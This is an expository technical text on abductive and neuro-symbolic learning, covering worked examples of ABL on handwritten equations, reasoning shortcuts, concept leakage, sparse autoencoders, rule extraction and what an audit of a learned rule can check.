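Dai, Xu and colleagues, in *Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning*, tested the framework in 2019 on handwritten equations. Each equation is a row of images that show 0, 1, + or =, and a label marks the whole equation as correct or incorrect. The individual images have no labels, and the learner also has to find out which operation "+" stands for. Together with a constraint from an earlier version, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning*, the declaration amounts to this:

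```
B    every equation has the form X + Y = Z, where X, Y and Z consist of 0s and 1s
     the operation works on X and Y digit by digit, from the last digit to the first
A    the symbol in each image
     the result for each pair of digits, such as 1 + 1 = 10
IC   no pair of digits has two different results
```

Training repeats four steps on small samples of equations:

1. The network labels every image.
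2. A logic program looks for results of the operation that make these labels agree with as many equation labels as possible.
3. If it finds none, the system blanks out a few image labels that are probably wrong, and abduction fills the blanks with symbols that restore consistency.
4. The network trains on the revised labels as if they were true.

At the start, the network might label all five images in an equation as 1. "11111" contains no operator, so no operation can make it a correct equation. If the system blanks out the second and fourth labels, abduction can fill them with + and = and assume that 1 + 1 = 1. Step 4 then trains the network to tell operators from digits. The assumed result may still be wrong, and other equations may contradict it.

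### One equation by hand

Suppose that the author declares "+" to be ordinary binary addition, so only the image labels are abducible. Five images show 1 + 0 = 1, and the equation is labelled correct. Four symbols in five positions allow 4⁵ = 1,024 readings. Only three of them are correct equations: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 + 0 = 1. (1 + 1 = 10 would need a sixth image.)

If the network reads "110=1", the plus sign is missing. Changing the second label to + is the only single change that gives a correct equation, and it produces the true reading, "1+0=1".

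If the network instead reads "1+1=1", there are more options:

| Change | Result | Correct equation |
|---|---|---|
| First digit becomes 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | yes |
| Second digit becomes 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | yes |
| Last digit becomes 0 | 1 + 1 = 0 | no |
| A digit becomes an operator, or an operator becomes another symbol | not of the form X + Y = Z | no |

Two corrections are equally small, and both satisfy the rules. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes the usual next step, selecting the consistent labels that best match the network's current predictions. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 1 and the second a probability of 0.6. Reading the digits as 1 and 0 has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and reading them as 0 and 1 has probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The system selects 1 + 0 = 1, which is correct.

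If the images instead show 0 + 1 = 1 and the network produces the same probabilities, the system makes the same selection, which is now wrong. The network misread one image, and the attempted correction leaves two images with wrong labels. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* points out that training on these labels can reinforce the mistake in later rounds.

The loop therefore uses a brave criterion, meaning that it needs only one set of labels that fits and then treats that set as if someone had recorded it. An equation labelled incorrect rules out fewer readings than one labelled correct. Of the eight readings with the right form, five are false equations, including 1 + 1 = 1, so the loop would not correct the network's misreading.

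### Limiting the changes

Dai and colleagues limit how many labels the system may change in each step, to two in the 2018 version. If abduction could replace every label, it could always restore consistency, but the result would have nothing to do with the images.

The limit also reduces the search. An equation of 26 images has about 67 million sets of labels that might be wrong, but only 351 of these contain one or two labels. The logic program can detect an inconsistency without being able to locate the wrong label, so the system learns by trial and error which labels to blank out. *A Smooth Transition Between Induction and Deduction* (2025) identifies the number of these attempts as the main reason abductive learning is slow, and proposes a faster method based on probabilistic perception of the symbols.

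### The first experiments

The 2019 experiments used 6,600 training equations, 300 for each length from 5 to 26 symbols. One set used ordinary handwritten digits and operators, and another used characters chosen at random from a collection of alphabets. Dai and colleagues compared abductive learning with three kinds of neural network that received the same images and equation labels. As the equations grew longer, the networks' accuracy quickly fell towards chance, while that of abductive learning stayed much higher. Abductive learning was about as accurate when trained on only the 1,200 shortest equations, of 5 to 8 symbols. In the 2018 version, its accuracy stayed above 80% for all lengths.

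Forty volunteers did worse than the system on a simplified version of the task, but they received only ten equations, so the comparison was not on equal terms.

In another experiment, the images showed chessboards with queens, castles and bishops, and the task was to decide whether any piece attacked another. The background knowledge contained the rules for how the pieces move. Abductive learning reached an accuracy of about 98%, compared with 74% for an image-recognition network. This shows how useful correct rules are, but only abductive learning had access to them. The NeurIPS conference accepted the paper despite what reviewers saw as the "toy-ish nature of the experiments" (NeurIPS, 2019).

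The equation system is also harder to audit than its declaration suggests. Different samples of equations can lead to different sets of results for the operation. The system keeps 50 of these sets, and a second neural network combines the answers they produce. An auditor can read each set, but no single set determines the final answer.

### Learning the rules and the labels together

Dai and Muggleton (2020), in *Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data*, extended the framework to learning whole programs. Their system, Meta_Abd, receives lists of images of handwritten digits and one number for each list, for example images of 1, 2 and 3 with the number 6. It has to learn both to recognise the digits and to calculate the number from them. The author declares three abducible relations, for addition, multiplication and equality, which the system may assume to hold between the images. The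 search runs as follows:

1. Meta_Abd proposes a program H, such as "add up all the digits".
2. It uses the program and the known number to derive equations that the labels must satisfy, here a + b + c = 6.
3. A constraint solver finds the labels that satisfy these equations.
4. Meta_Abd scores each combination of program and labels, and the network trains on the labels of the best one.

The score is

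```
score(H, z) = P(H) × P(z | images),   where P(H) = 6 / (π c)²
```

Here z is the list of labels and c is the size of the program. A program twice as long as another has a quarter of the prior probability, so it scores higher only if its labels are more than four times as probable.

The equations let confident labels determine uncertain ones. If three digits add up to 6 and the network labels two of them as 2 and 3 with high confidence, the remaining digit must be 1. But a wrong program can also fit wrong labels. If the network labels images of 1, 2 and 3 as 2, 2 and 3, a program that multiplies the last two digits still gives 6, so the equation reveals neither error. Even when the labels are correct, 1, 2 and 3 give 6 whether the program adds or multiplies them. Only another example can distinguish these two programs, such as 2, 3 and 4, which gives 9 when added and 24 when multiplied.

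Dai and Muggleton trained the system on 3,000 lists of two to five digits and tested it on lists of up to 100 digits. The table shows the results for sums, averaged over five runs. An LSTM is a neural network for sequences, and the NAC version adds a component designed for arithmetic.

| System | Digits recognised | Average error, 10 digits | Average error, 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta_Abd | 95.3% | 1.3 | 6.6 |
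| Meta_Abd, first trained on one labelled image per digit | 98.1% | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| LSTM | 9.8% | 44.3 | 449.8 |
| LSTM with NAC | 7.0% | 29.9 | 435.4 |

The sum of 100 random digits averages 450, so the plain LSTM was about as inaccurate as always answering zero. DeepProbLog, a system that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, received the correct program and only had to learn the digits, but its training on sums did not finish within 72 hours. Meta_Abd also sorted lists of seven images correctly in 87.4% of cases, compared with 80.5% for the best rival, which had a built-in sorting operation.

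The ten labelled images helped because the search can get stuck on a poor combination of program and labels. After training on them alone, the network recognised only 20% to 35% of digits, but this was enough to improve the final result.

### Accepting the predictions of several models

Abduction can also correct a network's output without retraining the network. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) uses abduction to combine several image-recognition models in an environment that differs from their training data. The only abducible is accept(i, c), which means that the system accepts model i's predictions of class c. The declared constraint is that no object belongs to two conflicting classes.

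Each model also has rules, learned from its training data, that flag probable errors. An object receives a class if a model predicts it, the system accepts that model for that class, and no rule flags the prediction. The system looks for the set of acceptances that assigns the most classes while keeping the conflict rate within a threshold δ.

Suppose model 1 labels three objects as trucks and model 2 labels the third object as a car. With δ = 0, the system can't accept both. It accepts model 1 for trucks, because this assigns a class to three objects instead of one. The third object is labeled a truck partly because model 1 also labeled the other two as trucks. If an error rule flags model 1's prediction for the third object, the system can accept both models, and the object is labeled a car.

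This reverses the usual preference for few assumptions, because accepting a prediction works like a default. The constraint has no effect when all the models make the same mistake, because their predictions don't conflict. Only an error rule can catch such a mistake, but the models' training data may not contain the conditions that cause it.

Leiva and colleagues tested the method on simulated aerial images with different weather conditions. Across 15 test sets, it improved accuracy by an average of 16.6% over the best individual model, and the F1-score, which combines precision and recall, by 13.6%. Both figures are relative, so an accuracy of 50% would rise to about 58%. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026) builds on this method and keeps the class constraint as the only domain knowledge for judging consistency, so that the method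 can transfer to new environments. Only the learned error rules contain knowledge about particular scenes. An auditor can therefore check the declared constraint quickly, but the choice between models depends mostly on rules that were learned rather than declared.

### Rule structures from a language model

*Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ILP-CoT, a method for learning a rule from a few images labelled positive or negative. Its network is a multimodal language model, which processes both text and images. The model first chooses predicates and lists facts about each image. It then proposes rules, but ILP-CoT keeps only their structure. For example, it reduces "dogs are blue" to "? are ?". Metagol, an ILP system, fills in this template using the listed facts and might return "cats are yellow".

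If Metagol finds no rule that fits the examples, the language model checks its facts again one at a time, and the system replaces any that the model now rejects. If Metagol still finds no rule, the language model discards the least relevant fifth of the predicates and proposes new structures. As a last resort, the process starts again with new predicates.

Peng and colleagues tested ILP-CoT on CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated images that follow rules such as "there is a grey sphere and a red cube". The training images contain misleading patterns that are absent from the test images. With the small model Qwen-7B, ILP-CoT classified 81.9% of the test images correctly. Qwen-7B alone reached 51.6%, and a similar sequence of prompts without Metagol reached 35.9%. NEUMANN, a system with expert background knowledge and a vision component trained on similar images, reached 97.4%.

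The gain was much smaller on 400 tasks from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in grids. Adding Metagol to the sequence of prompts raised the number of solved tasks from 37 to 41 with GPT-4o, from 40 to 45 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from 29 to 30 with Qwen-Max. Most of the improvement over the models' direct answers came from the prompts.

Peng and colleagues also measured how often the language model made each kind of error on CLEVR-Hans and how often ILP-CoT corrected it:

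| Error | Frequency | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 20–28% | 100% |
| Missing fact | 41–55% | 13–46% |
| Redundant fact | 69–86% | 8–28% |
| Wrong rule, in tasks with one true rule | 98% | 15% |

The test procedure may explain how accuracy reached 81.9% despite the low correction rate for rules. For each class, the system learned rules from 60 small groups of images and kept the most frequent one. A correct rule learned from 15% of the groups can still be the most frequent if the wrong rules all differ from one another.

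In ILP-CoT, the facts about the images are assumable, as in the other systems, but the language model also chooses the predicates and permitted rule structures and may replace them after a failure. In abductive concept learning, the user fixed the abducibles and permitted conditions before training. An auditor of ILP-CoT would need a log of every attempt to see which vocabulary was in use when the system accepted a rule. Metagol checks only that the rule fits the facts the language model listed, so the auditor would also need to compare those facts with the images.

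### When consistency determines the labels

Dai and colleagues concluded in 2018 that logical consistency can replace labels for the individual images. This depends on the declared rules. For example, if "+" means binary addition and the network gives similar shapes the same label, a correct equation made of three identical digits shows that the digit is 0, because only 0 + 0 = 0 has this form.

If the operation is unknown, consistency can't determine which digit is 0. For example, exclusive-or gives 0 for two equal digits and 1 for two different digits. Swapping the names 0 and 1 throughout turns it into the opposite operation, which gives 1 for equal digits, but doesn't change which equations are correct. One labelled image of a 0 would be enough to tell the digits apart. Training can also begin with labelled data, as in *Adaptive Data-Knowledge Alignment in Genetic Perturbation Prediction*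 (2025), where the assumable facts are a network's predictions for unlabelled cases. The system revises these predictions if they conflict with a knowledge base.

Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, studied which set of labels training selects when several sets are consistent. In their version of the loop, the network trains on an average of all consistent sets, weighted by their probabilities. They call the total probability of these sets the legal evidence. For the digits in "1+1=1", with the other labels taken as certain, the consistent readings are 1+0=1 and 0+1=1, so the legal evidence is 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42. The network therefore trains on the second image with a label that is 0.36 / 0.42, or 86%, a 0. If training lowers the probability that this image shows a 1 from 0.6 to 0.35, and the same probability for the first image stays at 0.9, the legal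 evidence rises to 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.62.

Gao and Jiang prove that the loop can't change a label, right or wrong, once the legal evidence exceeds one half. The theorem assumes two-valued labels, fixed image features and sufficiently small training steps. To change, a label would have to pass through a point where both of its values are equally likely. If any two consistent sets of labels differ in at least two labels, at most one of those values is consistent with any choice of the other labels, so the legal evidence at that point is at most one half.

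Gao and Jiang tested this on 24 photographs of birds and cats in six groups of four. They gave the model only the number of cats in each group, which left 9,216 consistent sets of labels. From each of 24 starting points, they trained four versions of the model that differed only in how an error on one photograph affected the predictions for the others. All 96 runs matched every count, but 93 mislabelled at least one photograph. From every starting point, the four versions reached four different sets of labels. In 288 further runs, they changed the training method after the legal evidence had passed one half, and no label changed.

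The choice of training algorithm had a similar effect. Whole networks were trained on 1,024 photographs with SGD and Adam, two common algorithms, from the same starting points. In the 28 cases where both networks matched all the counts, they disagreed on a median of 90 labels. The training algorithm therefore affected which facts the system assumed, although it appears in no abducible or constraint. On new photographs, each additional percentage point of mislabelled training images was associated with a drop in accuracy of about one percentage point relative to a network trained on the true labels.

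Training can also fail when only the true labels are consistent with the data. In another experiment, the learner saw pairs of photographs of birds and cats, with the number of cats in each pair. A count of 0 or 2 determines both labels, but a count of 1 doesn't show which photograph is the cat. Each of the 256 photographs appeared in one matching pair (two birds or two cats) and eight mixed pairs. All 96 runs found the true labels when the mixed pairs had 90% of the training weight, but at 98%, 25 runs labelled every bird as a cat and every cat as a bird. Checking the final labels against the counts would expose this failure, because the swapped labels give the wrong count for every matching pair. The same check would not detect the errors in the 93 runs that mislabelled photographs in the groups of four.

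## Where neural representations resist symbolic treatment

The models that matched every count of cats but mislabelled photographs had learned a reasoning shortcut, in which a network satisfies the rules and labels but assigns the wrong meanings to its concepts. A declared assumption such as "this photograph shows a cat" can then pass every check and still be false. A network can also encode extra information in a concept it predicts correctly, spread a concept over many neurons, or behave differently from the rules extracted from it.

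### Two readings of the same bits

Suppose that each training example consists of two images of a 0 or a 1, and that its label is "a XOR b", which is 1 if the two bits differ. The same network reads each image separately. It has four possible readings:

| Reading | Image of 0 | Image of 1 | Labels for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | yes |
| Swapped | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | yes |
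| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | no |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | no |

The swapped reading misidentifies every image but still gives the correct label each time. More examples can't reveal the error, because the data already contain all four combinations. The abductive learning loop would also accept this reading, since it requires only that the labels be consistent with the rules.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows how such an error can become dangerous. A car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights always makes the car stop when it should. But if an ambulance reuses this network with an extra rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, it may drive on when there are people on the road, because the network's report of a red light and no pedestrian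 satisfies all the constraints.

Marconato and colleagues also give a formula for counting the readings that fit. If g is the true combination of concepts in an example and α(g) is the combination that the network reports, the number is

```
|{ α in A : label(α(g)) = label(g) for every g in the training data }|
```

where A is the set of readings the network is able to learn. One of them is the intended reading and the rest are shortcuts. The count depends on the rule, the combinations in the training data and the network's architecture. A change to the training objective can reduce it further by penalising some readings that give the right labels.

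Architecture strongly affects how many readings fit the labels. A network that reads both bits at once can map each of the four combinations to either of the two that share its label, so 2⁴ = 16 readings fit. With three bits and a label for whether their sum is odd, the number is 4⁸ = 65,536. In experiments on the three-bit task, all the models that fitted the labels almost perfectly had learned a shortcut, although the training data were complete. When the models had to process each bit separately, none learned a shortcut. The formula explains this if the same network reads every bit, because swapping 0 and 1 in all three bits turns an odd sum into an even one, so the swapped reading no longer fits.

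### Conditions that leave one reading

If nothing restricts the network, shortcuts are ruled out only if every label comes from exactly one combination of concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) compares two rules for a pair of bits, a and b. The rule "2a + b" gives a different number for each combination, so it allows no shortcuts. The rule "a or b" gives 1 for three of the four combinations, so a network can confuse those three and still predict the correct label.

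A weaker condition is enough if the same network classifies each image separately. The rule only has to give different labels to examples that repeat different values, and the training data must contain such examples. The network classifies two images of a 1 the same way, so it outputs either 00 or 11. Addition gives these the labels 0 and 2, so the label shows which output is correct, while XOR gives 0 for both.

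Shortcuts can return when the training data lacks some combinations. One task in the 2023 experiments was to add two handwritten digits, with only 16 of the 100 possible pairs available for training. Half of these pairs contained only even digits and half only odd ones. The table gives F1-scores, in per cent, for the labels and then for the concepts. Semantic loss and logic tensor networks are two methods that penalise a network for breaking the rules during training.

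| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 85.1, 0.1 | 99.3, 0.2 | 98.1, 0.3 |
| With reconstruction | 79.8, 0.1 | 99.5, 0.1 | 76.3, 0.0 |
| With some digit labels | 84.9, 0.1 | 99.3, 21.5 | 98.1, 0.2 |
| With digit labels and entropy | 91.9, 88.0 | 99.4, 41.5 | 98.2, 98.6 |
| With all three | 95.4, 96.2 | 99.5, 47.2 | 98.1, 98.5 |

Reconstruction requires the network to redraw the image from its concepts and some style information, which discourages it from giving two digits the same name. The entropy term encourages it to use all the digits about equally often. Neither prevents it from swapping the names of two digits. Semantic loss had the most accurate sums, but its concepts were poor even with all three remedies, so choosing a method by label accuracy would have led to poor concepts.

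Another remedy is to train on several rules at once. In the 2025 overview's example, the training data consist of images of 4 and 5 labelled with their sum, 9, and images of 3 and 2 labelled with theirs, 5. The overview concludes that also labelling the pairs with their products, 20 and 6, leaves only the intended reading. This must be a mistake, because a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets both the sum and the product right. A third label for whether the first digit is larger would settle the order. In the 2023 experiments, which used a different selection of pairs, training on sums and products together raised DeepProbLog's concept score to 99.8%, compared with 0% for sums alone and 37.6% for products alone.

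### Checking the rules before training

Since shortcuts depend on the rules, a program can look for them before anyone trains a network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) does this with an answer set program that searches for unintended readings that satisfy the constraints. In one example, a network sorts images into four groups that stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first and last groups must add up to 3, and so must the two middle groups. Eight one-to-one readings satisfy these constraints. Fixing the first group as 0 leaves two readings, and also fixing the second as 1 leaves only the intended one.

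Checking only whether two names can be swapped can miss other renamings that satisfy the constraints. Suppose the constraints only require three symbols to follow one another in the cycle 0, 1, 2, 0. Swapping any two names breaks a constraint, but moving all three names one step along the cycle does not. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) revises the analysis of such renamings and examines when they account for the alternative readings that real rules allow.

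Takemura and colleagues tested their program on eight tasks from rsbench, a collection of benchmarks for reasoning shortcuts. They also tried to remove the shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one network output at a time:

| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts, one-to-one readings only | Outputs fixed to remove all shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
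| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | about 7, in 80% of runs |
| Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | no solution found |

The arithmetic rules determine most of the meanings by themselves. In Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the repair had to fix every output, so the rules determined almost nothing about the concepts' meanings. These figures may understate how much the rules would determine on the full datasets, because the constraints for the last four tasks came from only two to eight artificial examples, and more examples could exclude more readings. The search took about half a second or less per task, although the general problem is coNP-complete and the program stopped counting at 10,000.

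Fixing an output means labelling its concept, which may take very few labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes a method that compares each new image with labelled examples, or prototypes, of every concept. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept F1-score rose from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on a Kandinsky task. This works if images of the same concept lie close together in the network's internal representation.

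Real driving scenes are harder. In the 2023 experiments on BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog reached an F1-score of 71.4% for the car's actions but only 39.4% for the 21 concepts used to infer them. Training with concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5% but lowered the action score to 68.2%. Some of the concept labels for left turns were wrong. According to the 2025 overview, neither concept labels nor prototypes have removed all shortcuts on this task.

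Without concept labels, a developer can train several networks and compare their concepts. If they all predict the right task labels but disagree about the concepts, at least some have learned shortcuts. Agreement is weaker evidence that the concepts are right, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut. The training method also affects whether a network learns shortcuts. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) encodes rules and constraints in a single matrix and finds that how a system connects its rules to the network is critical for avoiding them.

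### Concepts that carry extra information

A predicted concept leaks when it carries information that does not belong to it, which can happen even if the prediction is correct. Researchers have studied leakage in concept bottleneck models, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines as two functions in sequence. The first predicts named concepts from the input, and the second predicts the label from those concepts.

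*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognises men by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". A simpler version shows how this can happen. Suppose that a dataset has equally many people in four groups, and that the network gives "young" these values:

| Person | Value of "young" | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
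| Older woman | 0.1 | no |
| Older man | 0.2 | no |
| Younger woman | 0.8 | yes |
| Younger man | 0.9 | yes |

The rounded values are correct for everyone, so the concept has an accuracy of 100%. But the exact values also encode each person's sex, so the second function can predict sex perfectly from the concept, even though age and sex are unrelated in this dataset.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two measures of leakage. To calculate concept-task leakage, we take the information about the label in a concept's predicted values and subtract the information in its true values. In the example, the true value carries 0 bits about a person's sex and the predicted value carries 1 bit, so the leakage is 1 bit before any scaling. Interconcept leakage is the corresponding measure for the information two concepts carry about each other.

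The amount of leakage measured can depend on the classifier used to detect it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* ranks the concepts by relevance to the label, trains one linear classifier on the true values of the least relevant ones and another on their predicted values, and compares the F1-scores. With "young" as the only concept, a linear classifier can only set a threshold, which gets at most three of the four groups right, so it would detect the leakage but underestimate it. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found in tests on mainly synthetic data that the choice of classifier affects the stability of their measure, and that XGBoost was the most reliable. Its decision trees could separate all four groups.

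A concept model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts properly. *Measuring What Matters* compared four kinds of concept model, with one run of each. Concept-task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model and 0.108 for a probabilistic variant. It was only 0.002 for a model called ECBM, but ECBM predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

Leakage and shortcuts undermine different parts of a declaration. Even if the atom young(anna) is true and the learned rule mentions only permitted conditions, leakage makes the rule's conclusion also depend on information that the declaration does not list. An auditor who changes "young" from 0.9 to 0 to test whether the conclusion depends on age will also remove the leaked information about sex.

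The simplest remedy is to pass only "yes" or "no" to the second function. This removes all the leakage in this example, but it can't remove leakage that comes from the network's errors. If the network sometimes mistakes older men for young people but never makes this mistake with older women, "young" becomes weak evidence that someone is male. The order of training also matters. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that researchers first found leakage in models that learned both functions together, and later in models where the second function learned from the first function's predictions. A third option is to train the second function on the true concept labels, so that it never learns to exploit the decimals.

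### Features spread over many neurons

Bottleneck models assign each named concept to a specific part of the network. In most other networks, a neuron has no assigned meaning and may respond to several unrelated properties of the input. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activations. These directions overlap, but the overlap causes little interference if only a few features are present at a time.

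Two neurons can represent three features in this way:

```
feature 1   (1, 0)
feature 2   (−0.5, 0.87)
feature 3   (−0.5, −0.87)
```

To read a feature, we multiply each neuron's activation by the matching component of the feature's direction, add the two products and replace a negative result with 0. If only feature 1 is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the three readings are 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If all three are present, the activations cancel out and every reading is 0. The first neuron takes part in all three features, so no single feature explains its activity.

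This representation depends on an undeclared assumption that the features rarely occur together, and the network gives no warning when that assumption is false. If the features stood for three symptoms, the rest of the network would receive the same input for a patient with all three as for a patient with none.

Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for recovering such features. An autoencoder of this kind is a second network that approximates an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions dᵢ from a large collection, each with a strength aᵢ of at least 0. A common version minimises

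```
‖x − Σ aᵢ dᵢ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ
```

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the active units. If training with these penalties gave every network a single complete list of basic features, an author could attach a predicate to each unit and declare some of those predicates abducible.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence against this hope. The researchers combined units from autoencoders of different sizes and showed that the lists of units are incomplete. They also trained further autoencoders on the directions the first ones had found. Units from a large autoencoder often turned out to be combinations of units from a smaller one, so they were not basic features either. The vocabulary available for a declaration therefore depends on the autoencoder size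 a researcher chooses.

The penalty can also make one feature absorb another. Suppose a network represents an ordinary bird by a direction b, and a penguin by b + p, where b and p are perpendicular and have length 1. An autoencoder with separate units for b and p needs a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2 to represent a penguin. If the second unit instead points in the direction of b + p, the autoencoder needs only √2 ≈ 1.41 and reconstructs the penguin equally well. Training therefore favours the second solution, in which the "bird" unit is active for every bird except penguins. This calculation doesn't show how often real autoencoders learn such a solution.

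Under a closed-world reading, a silent "bird" unit means that a penguin is not a bird. A rule such as "lays_eggs(X) if bird(X)" would then fail for penguins, and the error would look like an exception in the data. Declared knowledge can repair this particular fault:

```
bird(X) if bird_unit(X)
bird(X) if penguin_unit(X)
```

Someone must first discover that the second rule is necessary, for example by testing the constraint that every penguin is a bird. A declaration can thus define a symbol by several units, without requiring one unit for each symbol. Leask and colleagues likewise suggest that sparse autoencoders may still be useful, and that one option is to choose their size to suit the task.

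### Rules extracted from a network

Rule extraction, which researchers have worked on since the late 1980s, looks for rules that reproduce a network's output without interpreting its units. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) distinguishes the accuracy of extracted rules (their agreement with the true answers) from their fidelity (their agreement with the network). An auditor who wants to learn about the network needs fidelity.

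High fidelity on test data can hide a difference. Suppose that a very small network raises an alarm if

```
3·fever + 2·cough + 2·rash ≥ 4
```

where each symptom counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Any two symptoms are enough. If none of the patients on record has a cough and a rash without a fever, an extraction program might return only two rules:

```
alarm if fever and cough
alarm if fever and rash
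```

These rules agree with the network on every record but miss the first patient who has a cough and a rash without a fever. More test cases of the same kind don't help. If the rules and the network agree on 300 independent cases, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of such cases, but the result doesn't apply to a hospital with different patients.

The rules and the network agree on every patient who satisfies the constraint "fever if cough and rash", and a declaration can state this constraint. A program can then check each new patient against it and warn the staff when a patient violates it, which makes the declaration more informative than a fidelity of 100%.

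*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) calls a set of rules exhaustive if it allows at most one output for each input. The two alarm rules are exhaustive only if we take "no alarm" to be the output whenever no rule applies. Otherwise, they don't determine what the network does for a patient who has only a fever.

Exact extraction is possible for some networks. *NN2Rules* (2022) converts a network into a list of rules with 100% fidelity by design. The full list can be too long for anyone to read, so *NN2Rules* also tests shorter lists. These lose some fidelity, but the first few rules account for most of the fidelity of the full list. In the alarm example, the exact list would contain only one more rule, "alarm if cough and rash", but with 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are more than a million combinations to cover.

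*NeuroRule* (2026) compares networks with extracted rules on three clinical benchmarks. The rules were usually slightly less accurate than the network on data like the training data, but more accurate on data from outside that range. The paper attributes this to the rules capturing the data's underlying principles. The difference in accuracy also means that the rules and the network sometimes disagree. If one is right in 80% of cases and the other in 75%, they must give different answers in at least 5%. In those cases, an assumption that an auditor has checked in the rules may not hold for the network. A hospital could avoid this problem by using the rules themselves to make decisions, since they would then not need to match the network.

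### Reliable symbols only at the interface

One response to these obstacles is that a system needs reliable symbols only at its interface, where a person or another program uses its output. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a unit inside the network means "pedestrian", as long as the car stops when it should. The 2025 overview of reasoning shortcuts partly supports this, noting that shortcuts do no harm if the only aim is to predict accurate labels that comply with the rules.

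This defence holds only while the task stays the same. When the ambulance reuses the car's network, "pedestrian" becomes part of the interface between the network and a new rule. The same happens when the car explains to a passenger that it stopped for a red light. The view also limits which declared constraints mean what they appear to mean. The driving task has constraints of three kinds:

| Constraint | What the system can guarantee |
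|---|---|
| The car does not stop and move forward at once | The actions never conflict, whatever the concepts mean |
| The road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle | The two reported concepts agree, but both may be wrong |
| The car stops if there is a pedestrian | The car stops for every pedestrian that the network reports |

Only the first constraint lies entirely at the interface. A developer who wants the third to protect actual pedestrians has to test the network on images where someone has marked the pedestrians.

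## What an audit of a learned rule can check

Here, an audit is a check, by someone other than the builder, that a learned rule follows from stated data, background knowledge and declared assumptions. A rule "follows" if, together with the background knowledge and assumptions, it covers the examples in the declared sense and violates no constraint. A learned rule is never proved from its examples the way a theorem is proved from axioms.

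An auditable rule may be unreadable, inaccurate or unfair. A program can audit ten thousand rules that nobody has time to read. "Parents of sons are fathers" is readable but false, and it still passes an audit if the assumptions about who is a son are on record. A rule for setting salaries can follow exactly from a company's payroll and repeat the company's underpayment of women. Nobody can audit even a good rule if its builder has deleted the assumptions behind it.

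### What the builder has to keep

An auditor needs:

- the version of the data, examples and background knowledge that the learner used;
- the abducibles and the conditions that rules could contain;
- the integrity constraints and the definition of "satisfies";
- the assumptions the learner made for each example;
- a record of every rule, label or assumption that the system later withdrew, with the reason.

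Much of this takes little space. In the family run that *ACL for learning abductive theories* documents, a single line declares the abducibles: `abducibles([male(_),female(_)])`.

The data version matters because records change. If the record that david is female arrived after training, an auditor who uses today's data will find a contradiction, even though the learner handled its training data correctly. The revision record matters because the final rules don't show how the system settled earlier conflicts. If the system kept the father rule by discarding david's label, the rule looks the same as it did before.

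### Five checks on the father rule

The rule is "father(X, Y) if parent(X, Y) and male(X)", and the learner assumed male(david). The auditor first replays the derivation with that assumption. father(john, mary) and father(david, steve) should follow, and father(kathy, ellen) and father(john, steve) should not. If the replay gives these results, the stated inputs are sufficient to produce them. To check whether the learner would choose this rule again, the auditor would have to repeat the search with the same settings.

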